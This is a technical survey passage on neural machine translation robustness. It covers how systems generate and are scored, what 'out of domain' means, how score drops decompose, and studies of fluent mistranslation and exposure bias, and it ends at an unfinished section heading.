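# Out-of-domain robustness of neural machine translation and the gap between sentence-level and document-level benchmarks

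## How machine translation works and how it is scored

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text or speech from one human language into another. Almost all current systems are neural, meaning that one large network, trained on examples, produces the translation piece by piece. Researchers usually judge a system on a held-out set, which is text they keep out of training but draw from the same kind of source as the training text. For most of the field's history, this text consisted of clean, edited sentences, which systems translated and researchers scored one at a time. Users also translate leaflets on specialist subjects, misspelt posts, speech transcripts and whole reports. Robustness is how little translation quality falls on such input, and a high score on clean sentences does not guarantee it. The difference in quality comes from both how the systems generate text and how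 researchers score it.

### Translation as next-token prediction

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, describe translation as a search: given a source sentence x, find the target sentence y with the highest conditional probability p(y | x). Nobody can list every possible y, so neural models break the probability into a chain of small predictions:

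p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the translation, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the source and every target token before it. Take the German sentence "Es regnet" and the candidate "It is raining". If the model gives "It" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, "is" 0.8 after "It", and "raining" 0.95 after "It is", the candidate as a whole has a probability of about 0.68. (A real system also predicts a marker for the end of the sentence, and it usually keeps several promising beginnings in play at once, a procedure known as beam search.)

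The system predicts each token from the source text x and the tokens it has already produced, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. If x is a single sentence, the sentence before it in the document has no influence on the translation.

Tokens are often smaller than words. A network needs a fixed vocabulary, typically 30,000 to 50,000 words in the early systems, but new names, compounds and inflected forms keep appearing. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression method, to split words into smaller units. The procedure starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair within the words of the training text into a new symbol, for a set number of rounds. Common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. In the paper's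 toy example, a vocabulary learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Hardly any word is then unknown, even if it is misspelt, though the pieces of a misspelling may seldom have appeared next to each other in training.

The design that established neural machine translation has an encoder, which turns the source tokens into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which produces the target tokens one by one, using a weighted mix of those vectors at each step. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced this weighting, called attention, so that each target word could draw on different source words. Training uses a parallel corpus, a large collection of source sentences paired with translations, and adjusts the network's parameters to make each given translation as probable as possible, token by token. The network therefore comes to fit the subject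 matter, wording and spelling of that corpus, and the training objective doesn't cover any other kind of text. The Transformer, which replaced this design as the standard architecture after 2017, changed the internal structure of the encoder and decoder but still predicts the target tokens one by one.

A large language model applies the same chain without a dedicated encoder. Its developers train it to predict the next token in very large amounts of running text, most of it unrelated to translation. To get a translation, a user writes a prompt with an instruction and the source text, and the model continues it. The prompt takes the place of x and can hold a whole document.

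*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of that year's 36 submissions used such models, usually after further training on translation. WMT is the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks supply the field's main benchmarks. Some recent entries add steps to the basic prediction. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to produce a series of candidate translations, refining as it goes, and then have language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

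### Why the sentence became the unit

Parallel corpora begin as documents, which their builders usually broke into sentences. *DocHPLT* (O'Brien, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, which split each text into sentences, aligned these with their counterparts in the other language, and discarded any sentence that had no counterpart or more than one. Later projects ignored document boundaries altogether, treating a web crawl as an unordered collection of sentences and searching the other language for the closest match to each. *Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext* (Wicks, Post and Koehn, 2024) points out that this method makes it impossible to reconstruct the original texts. It also reports that eight of the ten largest corpora on OPUS, a public repository of parallel text, were sentence-level in February 2024.

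The networks of the time could not have done much with longer passages. The first encoder-decoders squeezed the entire source into one vector of fixed length. Bahdanau and colleagues removed that bottleneck but still trained their models only on sentences of up to 30 or 50 words. Translating one sentence at a time was also convenient. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023) observe in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* that in most languages of interest a sentence is a reasonable unit of meaning, and that a service can translate many sentences in parallel, which keeps costs and waiting times down.

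Short units were also more practical to rate. A person can judge an isolated sentence quickly, and budgets were so tight that organisers often used inexperienced raters. Rating a whole paragraph takes longer and requires more concentration, so the same budget pays for fewer scores, and raters agree less.

Many of these constraints no longer apply. Language models routinely train on passages of thousands of tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues released 124 million aligned document pairs, covering 50 languages paired with English. But most of the world's languages still have no document-level parallel text, and test sets still follow conventions from when systems translated one sentence at a time.

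FLORES-200 is the most widely cited of these. It grew out of FLORES-101, which Goyal, Gao and colleagues assembled in 2021 and described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. They chose 842 English articles from three Wikimedia projects (Wikinews, the children's books of Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage) and took typically three to five consecutive sentences from each. This gave 3,001 sentences, averaging 21 words. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to extend translation to neglected languages, doubled the coverage to 204 languages, all with the same content. Independent reviewers checked the professional translations, which needed a quality score of 90 out of 100 to be included. Developers tune their systems on the "dev" portion (997 sentences) and report scores on the "devtest" portion (1,012 sentences).

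Because the set has the same sentences in every language, researchers can test any pair, including ones such as Xhosa to Zulu that no other benchmark covered, but every source text outside English is itself a translation. The references, the human translations against which researchers compare system output, also vary in quality. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had one native speaker per language re-examine 50 sentences each in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani. All four languages scored below 90, with Jinghpaw at 40 and Japanese at 76. The sample is small, and the team had to devise its own formula because the FLORES-101 paper does not give one, so the scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. Still, only one of the 50 Jinghpaw sentences passed as correct. The set now continues under the name FLORES+.

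The older WMT news sets covered a narrower range of text and ran for more years. Each year the organisers published fresh news text with human translations, and researchers usually tuned their systems on earlier years' sets and reported scores on the latest. Bahdanau and colleagues tuned on the 2012 and 2013 sets and tested on the 3,003 sentences of 2014. Sennrich and colleagues trained an English–German system on 4.2 million sentence pairs, tuned it on the 2013 set and reported scores for 2014 and 2015. A decade of published progress was therefore measured largely on edited journalism. WMT has since renamed its news task the General task and widened it to social media, speech and fiction. In 2025 it moved to paragraph-sized segments, where a segment is the unit of text translated or scored at a time.

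### What the scores measure

Evaluators judge a translation on adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning of the source) and fluency (whether it reads well in the target language). Human protocols measure both qualities, and automatic metrics approximate them at lower cost.

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how much a system's output overlaps with a reference translation. It calculates what share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It penalizes output that is shorter than the reference, since otherwise a system could score well by producing only a few words likely to match. Scores run from 0 to 1, but most papers print them as 0 to 100.

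chrF does the same kind of counting with characters, so it penalizes a word with the right stem and the wrong ending less. By default, according to Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, it compares runs of one to six characters. It combines precision (how much of the output is in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference is in the output), giving recall more weight. Its scores also run from 0 to 100.

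COMET replaces counting with a neural network trained on past human ratings. It takes the source, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a human would give. Early versions produced scores without fixed limits; the widely used 2022 model gives a number between 0 and 1. Quality estimation (QE) uses only the source and the translation, so it can be used where no reference exists, for instance to filter training data or at WMT in 2026, where the organisers planned to do without human references for many language pairs (WMT, 2026). Both kinds of network depend on the ratings they were trained on, and they can fail on the same unfamiliar texts as the translation systems.

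MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is the most thorough human evaluation protocol. Trained annotators mark every error in a segment and give it a category and a severity, which a formula converts into a penalty. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) assigns 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major one, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, and 25 to a passage too garbled to analyse. Its scheme limits annotators to five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Some papers reverse the sign so that higher is better.

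Error Span Annotation (ESA), from Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues' *Error Span Annotation* (2024), is a cheaper compromise. Annotators highlight errors as minor or major without classifying them, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their highlights in view. Under the instructions in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), 0 means that nearly all information is lost, 66 that the translation keeps most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes, and 100 that meaning and grammar are perfect. Scoring directly also avoids a quirk of uncapped penalty totals, which double when a text is twice as long but has the same density of errors. *Contrastive ESA* (July 2026) describes a variant in which annotators see several translations of the same document together and score them in steps of five.

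Word overlap with a reference translation can be a poor measure of whether a translation has the right meaning. Suppose a French leaflet contains the sentence "Le patient ne doit pas prendre ce médicament avec du lait", and the reference is "The patient must not take this medicine with milk." One system writes "now" instead of "not", which reverses the instruction. Another translates the instruction correctly but words it differently from the reference.

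| Translation | BLEU | chrF | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient must now take this medicine with milk. | 66 | 91 | 5 |
| The patient is not allowed to take this drug with milk. | 0 | 53 | 0 |

Counting the full stop as a word, the dangerous version shares 9 of its 10 words with the reference, 7 of its 9 two-word sequences, 5 of its 8 three-word sequences and 3 of its 7 four-word sequences. The safe version shares 8 of 12, 4 of 11, 1 of 10 and 0 of 9. BLEU uses the geometric mean of these fractions, so the single zero gives the safe version a score of zero. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such zeros are rare and many chance differences in wording cancel out. This helps when comparing two systems that differ throughout, but not when looking for a rare error that changes one word and ruins the meaning.

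### A forum post and a forty-sentence report

An English–German system that translates one sentence at a time might score well on clean news and then be given a forum post such as "anyone elses laptop dieing after teh update?? its brand new". The system receives "dieing" and "teh" as word fragments, in combinations that rarely or never appeared in its training text, which had "dying" and "the". The apostrophes in "else's" and "it's" are also missing. The system may still translate the post well, but the news score is no evidence either way, because the news test set contained no sentences like these.

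A user uploads an engineer's report of forty correctly spelt sentences. The third introduces a pump, and the thirty-first reads "It failed again." The German pronoun should be "sie", to agree with the feminine noun "die Pumpe", but the system translates that sentence without the earlier ones and produces "es". The translation is correct German on its own, so a rater who sees only that sentence has no grounds to mark it down. An overlap metric counts one wrong word in about eight hundred, assuming twenty words a sentence.

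## What "out of domain" means and what a drop in score measures

The misspelt forum post and the engineer's report differ from clean news sentences in different ways, and the report may also contain pump terminology that a news corpus lacks. The term "out of domain" has several meanings, and researchers often apply it to all such text. They also often treat the fall in score as a measure of how much worse the system translates that text, although part of the fall may have nothing to do with the system.

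### Topic, genre and provenance

The usual definition comes from Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, who in 2017 described a domain as a corpus from a particular source, which may differ from others in topic, genre, style or formality. *EnSiTa* (Ranathunga, de Silva et al., 2026), a study of translation between English, Sinhala and Tamil, still uses it. The definition is convenient because every corpus has a name, but it leaves open which differences matter.

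*What's in a Domain?* (van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes topic from genre. Topic is the general subject of a text, such as sport or health, while genre covers its function, style and text type. A news report and a reader's comment on the same election share a topic but differ in genre. Provenance is where the text came from, such as a website or a published dataset.

To compare the effects of topic and genre, researchers collected Arabic news articles and readers' comments on the same articles, then trained a system on equal amounts of both genres. It scored 19.9 BLEU on the news and 16.0 on the comments, a gap of 3.9 points, whereas the five topics differed by only 0.6 on average. Some of the genre gap came from spelling errors, which made up 43% of the unknown words in a hand-checked sample of the comments and 6% of those in the news. The system was an older statistical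 one that pieced translations together from stored phrases, but genre still matters for neural models. Ranathunga and colleagues found that the conversational language of film subtitles was the hardest for a pretrained translation model to learn from other kinds of text.

People do not easily recognise these properties. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 9,100 English sentences for genre and topic. Agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from fiction. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) argues that domain is not a property of individual sentences, since many are neutral and would fit in any domain. A test set of isolated sentences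 can therefore seem more familiar than the documents they came from.

A label such as "medical" is vague, since it might mean clinical reports or public health advice, so Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, prefers to define domains by provenance (where the text comes from), which anyone can check. Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, objects that the provenance of a new text is often unknown, and that a source label either applies or doesn't, while topics and genres overlap. Provenance works well for naming a test set, but researchers usually need topic and genre to explain why a system did badly on it.

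### Robustness as a comparison of two averages

A definition of robustness can do without domain labels altogether. Call the distribution of text that resembles the training data P, and the distribution of the test text Q. In an example from *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), P is mostly news and Q is social media comments. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare a model's expected error under the two distributions. With quality in place of error, this becomes:

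drop = E_P[s(x)] − E_Q[s(x)]

Here s(x) is the quality of the system's translation of a source text x, and E is the average over texts drawn at random from the distribution named beside it. A system is more robust if its drop is smaller. A test set is a sample from one of these distributions, so its mean score estimates that distribution's average. BLEU fits this description only loosely, because it pools its counts over the whole test set.

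Robustness in this sense refers to a particular P and Q. A system that copes with typos may fail on contracts. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) uses "domain robustness" for the case in which Q is a domain absent from training. A small drop in score does not guarantee quality, since a system that translates everything equally badly has no drop.

Q can differ from P in two ways. Often only the source texts change, while the correct translation of any given sentence stays the same. This is called covariate shift. In concept shift, the correct translation of the same sentence changes. Saunders gives the example of two customers who submit the same sentence but prefer different terms in the translation. If the reference translations in a new test set follow different conventions, a system's score on an overlap metric may fall even though its translations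 are no worse.

Domain shift is also a matter of degree. Ranathunga and colleagues compared word frequencies in the English side of their corpora using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. News and government text were among the closest pairs, at 0.12 to 0.18, while subtitles and health text were among the furthest apart, at 0.34 to 0.40. For a model trained from scratch, greater divergence correlated with lower scores (−0.56). The correlation was weaker for pretrained models, which had been trained on a lot of other text.

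### Three hard cases

A newspaper article about a new cancer drug has the same provenance and genre as a news system's training text, but it contains some specialist vocabulary. If Q is news in general, the article is an ordinary but infrequent example of it. A test set of only such articles is a different distribution, though the training text covers it to some extent. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) calls this "subset coverage" and distinguishes it from a matched test and from a test on domains that the training data lacks. "In domain" would therefore be a fair label for the article, but it would not show the specialist vocabulary, which is the one feature likely to cause errors.

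Suppose the journalist who wrote the article also tweets about the drug. The author and topic stay the same, but the genre changes. Sorting text by author would group the tweets with the article, but sorting by platform would not. The definition by distributions depends instead on how often the training text contained anything similar, and a corpus of edited news has few hashtags, clipped sentences or abbreviations. The comments in van der Wees and colleagues' test set were well-formed but still scored lower than news on the same stories.

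It is harder to tell whether a test set is out of domain for a large language model, because developers often don't disclose the training text and outsiders therefore can't describe P. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it. Large language models also go through several stages of training, each with its own data. For example, *PAMT* (2026) describes test sets of conversation, e-commerce and social media text as out of domain because the reinforcement-learning data contained none of these domains, but the data from earlier stages may have included them.

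A model may even have been trained on the test set. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found that about 10% of their test examples were already in public training data. After removing these, they added test sentences with their translations to the training text of an 8-billion-parameter model, which raised its score by up to 30 BLEU points. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, examined Bloomz, a model whose documented training data includes FLORES-200. On that benchmark it scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the languages they tested. On two other test sets, its scores from English into three of these languages (Malayalam, Odia and Tamil) were close to zero. With FLORES as P and another set as Q, the score would drop sharply, mostly because the model had memorised FLORES.

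With such models, it is safer to compare two named test sets and make no claim about training. Testing on text published after the developers collected their data is the best protection against memorisation, which is one reason WMT uses fresh sources each year.

### Why a raw drop misleads

Suppose a developer trains one system on legal text and another on medical text, using the same design and equal amounts of data, and tests each on both kinds of text. The scores below are invented.

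| | Tested on law | Tested on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on law | 40 | 25 |
| Trained on medicine | 35 | 32 |

The law system scores 40 on law and 25 on medicine, a drop of 15 points. A system of the same design trained on medicine scores 32 on medicine, so 7 of those points are due to the law system's lack of medical training. The other 8 reflect the medical test text, which is harder for both systems or at least scores lower.

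Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give these quantities names. The "source drop" (15) is the fall from the system's score on its own domain, and the "target drop" (7) is the shortfall against a system trained on the new domain. The "in-domain difference" (8) is the gap between the two systems' scores on their own domains:

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

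The source drop alone can understate or overstate the loss from a change of domain. The medicine system scores 3 points higher on law than on medicine, 35 against 32, because the law text is easier, but it is still 5 points below a system trained on law, which scores 40. A developer who looked only at the source drop could miss that loss. The law system, in turn, falls 15 points when it moves to medicine, from 40 to 25. If the medicine system had scored only 22 on medicine, the law system would be the better of the two there, and its fall would not be evidence of poor robustness.

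Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven language tasks, none of them translation. They concluded that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. For language models prompted with a few examples, differences in difficulty accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in source drop, depending on the task. Fine-tuned models more often also lost performance because of the shift itself.

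Published translation scores allow a similar calculation. Müller and colleagues' medicine-trained system scored 61.5 BLEU on medicine, 25.3 on law and 1.1 on the Koran, while a control system trained on all the domains scored 62.3 on law and 15.9 on the Koran. The shift therefore accounts for the entire 36-point fall on law, but for only about 15 of the 60 points lost on the Koran. This is a rough split, because the control system also had more training data. Pretraining has since reduced the cost. In Ranathunga and colleagues' experiments with a pretrained translation model, the largest penalty was on subtitles, where training on the best alternative domain gave 56.9 instead of 60.4. (These scores are in chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words.)

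How much of a drop comes from the test text depends on the model and the target language. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) defines a text's difficulty as the quality that a particular model achieves when translating it into a particular language. In Ranathunga and colleagues' results, subtitles were among the hardest domains for a model trained from scratch and the easiest for the pretrained one. Comparisons on "equal data" also need care when data is counted in sentences. The subtitles averaged 7.7 English words per sentence and the Bible verses 25.2, so 5,000 verses contain more than three times as much text as 5,000 subtitles.

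Cai and colleagues offer a more detailed decomposition that doesn't require a second system. It separates the effects of a larger share of hard but familiar examples, of unfamiliar examples, and of changes in the right answer. They demonstrated it on census tables and satellite images. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) extends the approach but says that applying such methods directly to text needs more work.

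Training a second system is usually not feasible for a commercial language model. An easier check is to run two models on the same pair of test sets. If one falls by 15 points and the other by 10, the change of text is the same for both, so the 5-point difference must come from the models. The comparison still doesn't show how much of either fall was avoidable.

### Matched controls for noise and for the unit of translation

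Comparing the law and medicine systems on the same medical text isolates the effect of training. Noise and document context need different controls.

Noise is the easier of the two because an editor can write a clean version of each noisy text. For example, "anyone elses laptop dieing after teh update??" becomes "Is anyone else's laptop dying after the update?", and the same system translates both. Suppose human raters give its translations an average of 88 on clean news, 70 on original forum posts and 82 on the corrected posts (these numbers are also invented). Of the 18-point drop from news to posts, 12 points come from spelling and punctuation, and the other 6 come from everything else that separates posts from news, such as topic and genre. RoCS-MT, a test set of online posts, contains paired versions of this kind.

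The result depends on how much the editor changes. Correcting "teh" changes only the spelling, but reducing "soooo good" to "so good" removes emphasis that a translation should keep. Raters should therefore judge both translations against the meaning of the original post, because otherwise the system gets credit for an easier task.

To isolate the effect of the unit of translation, a tester can have one system translate the same document twice, once sentence by sentence and once whole. The tester joins the separate sentence translations back together, and the same raters read both versions as complete documents. With the engineer's report, the whole-document version has a chance of getting the German pronoun for the pump right. Comparing a sentence benchmark with a document benchmark doesn't isolate this effect, because the texts also differ, and often the scoring method does too.

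Even this control combines two effects. Translating the whole report supplies context, which may help, but it also makes the input longer, which may hurt, and the two can cancel out. A third run, in which the system translates one sentence at a time with the preceding text in the prompt for reference, helps to separate them. The system then has the earlier context but only a short passage to produce.

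| Suspected cause | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | test text, system design, amount of training data | domain of the training data |
| Noise | system, intended meaning | original or normalised source |
| Unit | system, document, scoring method | sentence by sentence or whole |

### Four premises behind a sentence-level score

A company that reads of a high score on a sentence benchmark may conclude that the system will translate its own documents well, and better than a rival with a lower score. That conclusion rests on four premises:

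1. The test text resembles the text that the system will meet in use.
2. A document's quality is the sum of its sentences' quality.
3. The metric is equally valid on both kinds of text.
4. The order of systems stays the same.

The assumption that a benchmark resembles a company's text fails if translation quality is lower on a sample of that text and a comparison with a matched control shows that part of the drop is due to unfamiliar subject matter or noise. A difference in vocabulary alone is not enough, since a robust system might translate the new words just as well.

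The premise that a document's quality is the sum of its sentences' quality would be false if two translations of a document scored the same sentence by sentence, but readers of the whole document rated them differently. For example, a German translation of a contract might use two different words for "the Supplier", each acceptable in its own sentence, and leave readers unsure whether there are two suppliers.

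Testing the metric requires human ratings on both the benchmark and the new text. The metric may agree less with the human ratings on the new text, which makes it a worse guide to which translation is better. Or it may rank translations correctly but give a higher or lower score for the same human rating. Its scores can then still be used to compare translations of the new text, but a drop in score from the benchmark to the new text is weak evidence that translation quality fell.

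The premise about order is partly independent of the others. If every system loses ten points on the company's documents, their ranking stays the same, and the benchmark is still useful for choosing a system, though not for deciding whether its output is good enough to publish unedited. Two systems a fraction of a point apart may swap places on a second sample of the same news text, so a reversal refutes the premise only if it is larger than that variation would explain.

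## Unfamiliar subject matter and fluent mistranslation

Whether a benchmark resembles a company's documents depends partly on subject matter. The most direct way to measure the effect of unfamiliar subjects is to train a system on one domain and test it on another. In early experiments of this kind, systems produced many fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Systems with broader training lose much less translation quality on unfamiliar subjects, although fine-tuning them on a narrow range of text can bring back part of the loss.

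### Five domains, five systems

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, took five German–English corpora: EU law, medical documents, text from open-source software projects (IT), the Koran and film subtitles. They trained a separate neural system on each corpus and tested it on held-out text from all five. They also trained a system on all the data together. The corpora varied greatly in size, from 3 million words for IT to 114 million for subtitles. The neural systems received these BLEU scores:

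| Trained on | Law | Medical | IT | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Medical | 3.9 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| IT | 1.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Koran | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| All five | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |

The five specialised systems averaged 30.9 on their own domains and 3.9 on the others. Difficult test text cannot explain the drop, because the system trained on all the data did well on the same sentences. On law, for example, it scored 30.5, while the medical system scored 3.9.

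Koehn and Knowles ran the same experiment with older, phrase-based statistical systems. These averaged 31.7 on their own domains, about the same as the neural systems, and 6.8 on the others. They beat the neural systems in 17 of the 20 mismatched combinations. Both out-of-domain averages are very low, and the five domains are much further apart than, say, parliamentary debates and news commentary, so the results are close to a worst case.

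Neural and statistical systems also failed differently. One subtitle read "Schaue um dich herum", which means "Look around you". The neural system trained on IT text translated it as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." The statistical system trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around." A reader who knows no German can see that the statistical output is broken but has no reason to doubt the sentence about souls. A fluent translation whose content is unrelated to the source is called a hallucination.

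### Counting the hallucinations

Müller and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Transformer trained only on the medical corpus. By then neural systems had caught up with statistical ones on unfamiliar text. Across the other four domains, the neural system averaged 11.7 BLEU and the statistical one 11.8. The neural system was 3 points ahead on the conventional test set of held-out medical text, but this advantage did not carry over to other subjects.

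The two systems tied in BLEU but made very different kinds of errors. One of the researchers rated 100 sentences per domain for adequacy and fluency, without knowing which system had produced them, and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. The neural system hallucinated in 2% of medical sentences and 35% of the others, compared with 1% and 4% for the statistical system. The sample was small and had a single rater, but only 2% of the human reference translations mixed in as a control were counted as hallucinations. In one case the neural system translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

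Müller and colleagues then tried several remedies. Subword regularization splits the training words into different pieces on each pass, so the model does not depend on one split. Distillation trains a second model of the same design on the first model's translations. Reconstruction adds a training objective that requires the model to recover the source sentence from its own translation. Reranking produces 50 candidate translations and chooses among them partly by how probable the source is given each candidate. The team also tested the remedies on translating German blog posts into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 speakers, using systems trained mainly on legal text.

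| Remedy | German–English, unfamiliar domains (BLEU) | German–Romansh, blogs (BLEU) | Hallucinations, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 18.9 | 35% |
| Subword regularization | 11.2 | 20.1 | 37% |
| Distillation | 13.1 | 19.3 | 33% |
| Reconstruction | 12.5 | 21.2 | 29% |
| Reconstruction and reranking | 13.0 | 21.6 | not rated |

Reconstruction reduced hallucination the most but made the output somewhat less fluent. Subword regularization made the output more fluent but no more adequate, which is of little use when fluency is already misleading. No combination of remedies raised the medical system's average on the same four German–English test sets by more than 1.5 BLEU. The control system trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 BLEU on those sets, nearly 24 points above the medical system.

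### How a fluent mistranslation comes about

Hallucination becomes likely when the source text influences the next token too little compared with the tokens the system has already produced.

Mistranslation often starts with unfamiliar words. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, 2.4% of the words in the medical test set had never occurred in training, compared with 9.4% in law and 18% to 20% in the other three domains. The system splits such words into pieces, which may carry little information about the meaning. In Koehn and Knowles' study, a system split "einkesselte" ("surrounded") into "ein", "kes", "sel" and "te", and produced a sentence in which police had "stabbed" a man. Splitting works well for names, which a system can copy piece by piece. Overall, the same system translated unseen words correctly more often than its statistical counterpart (60% against 53%). Pourmostafa Roshan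 Sharami notes that newer systems can still misinterpret specialist terms if they split them badly.

Unknown words only partly explain poor out-of-domain translation. The IT test set had the highest share of them, yet the medical system scored 17.1 BLEU there and only 3.4 on subtitles. A sentence made entirely of common words can also be unfamiliar if the training text never combined them in that way.

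The encoder turns the source tokens into vectors whether or not it has learned anything useful about them. For an unfamiliar sentence, these vectors may be unlike any that the decoder learned to use. A phrase-based system has to account for every source word, if only by copying it into the output, but a neural decoder has no such requirement and can in effect ignore the source. The probability of the next token then depends almost entirely on the tokens before it:

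p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ≈ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The decoder is a language model of the training domain, so it produces fluent text about the subjects in its training data. Müller and colleagues give an example in which this happens partway through a sentence. The source, "die Produktion in der Türkei entspricht 1,3 % der chinesischen Produktion", compares production in Turkey with production in China. The system trained on medical text wrote "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". It garbled the subwords of "Türkei" but translated most of the rest correctly as far as "Chinese". In medical text, "Chinese" often begins the name of this cell line, which manufacturers use to make drugs, and the system completed the name.

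The usual training method may make such errors worse. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens of a human translation, a procedure called teacher forcing. In use, it predicts from its own previous output, which may already contain a mistake. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Because the preceding tokens are always correct in training, the model can learn to rely on them heavily, and it is not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

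### Exposure bias put to the test

Researchers disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. Some argued in 2018 that the field had overstated it, since the later parts of a sentence are also harder to translate for linguistic reasons. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) looked for a direct link between exposure bias and hallucination, using the same medical training data and test domains as Müller and colleagues.

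They first measured how strongly the model distinguished a correct translation from an irrelevant one. For each unfamiliar source sentence, they calculated the probability that the model gave to each token of the reference translation and to each token of a random medical sentence of the same length. The reference had a clear advantage only in the first few positions. After that, the model gave the tokens of both sentences similar probabilities, so a system that starts an irrelevant translation is unlikely to return to a correct one. On medical source text, the reference had a much larger advantage at the start, so the model was unlikely to begin an irrelevant sentence.

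Wang and Sennrich then trained the model further with a method that avoids exposure bias. In minimum risk training, the model generates several translations of each training sentence, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce the expected loss, or risk:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum is over the four translations ỹ sampled for each sentence. P is the model's probability for each translation, rescaled so that the four add up to 1. Δ is the loss, defined as 1 minus the sentence-level BLEU score against the reference y. Suppose there are only two samples, with losses of 0.4 and 0.9 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The risk is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75. If training swaps the two probabilities, the risk falls to 0.55. The model learns from its own complete translations, including bad ones, instead of from the correct beginnings of reference translations.

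On unfamiliar domains, minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% for one version of the model, and from 33% to 26% for a second version trained with label smoothing (a common technique for reducing overconfidence). Average BLEU on those domains rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points. It hardly changed on medical text, the training domain, so a developer who tested only on held-out medical sentences would have seen little benefit.

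Some of the remaining errors also became easier to spot after minimum risk training. The German sentence "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", from the Koran, means "So do not listen to the deniers". The original model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines", a standard warning in medicine leaflets. After minimum risk training, the model produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which is still wrong but reproduces part of the unknown word "Ableugner".

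A wider beam search also increased hallucination. With label smoothing, hallucinations made up 33% of the output when the search kept four partial translations and 39% when it kept 50, while BLEU fell from 11.2 to 9.4. A wider search keeps more unlikely openings, some of which lead to stock phrases with a high probability. With minimum risk training, BLEU fell less, from 12.0 to 10.9.

These results support the exposure-bias account, but about a quarter of the translations were still hallucinations after the extra training, so exposure bias is only one of the causes. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of exposure bias, because minimum risk training both exposes the model to its own output and rewards whole sentences for resembling the reference, which could reduce hallucination by itself. The two raters agreed only moderately, at 0.54 out of 1 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency.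 *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a simpler way to reduce exposure bias, which keeps the training objective unchanged and replaces some of the preceding target tokens with random ones during training.

### From the New Testament to Genesis

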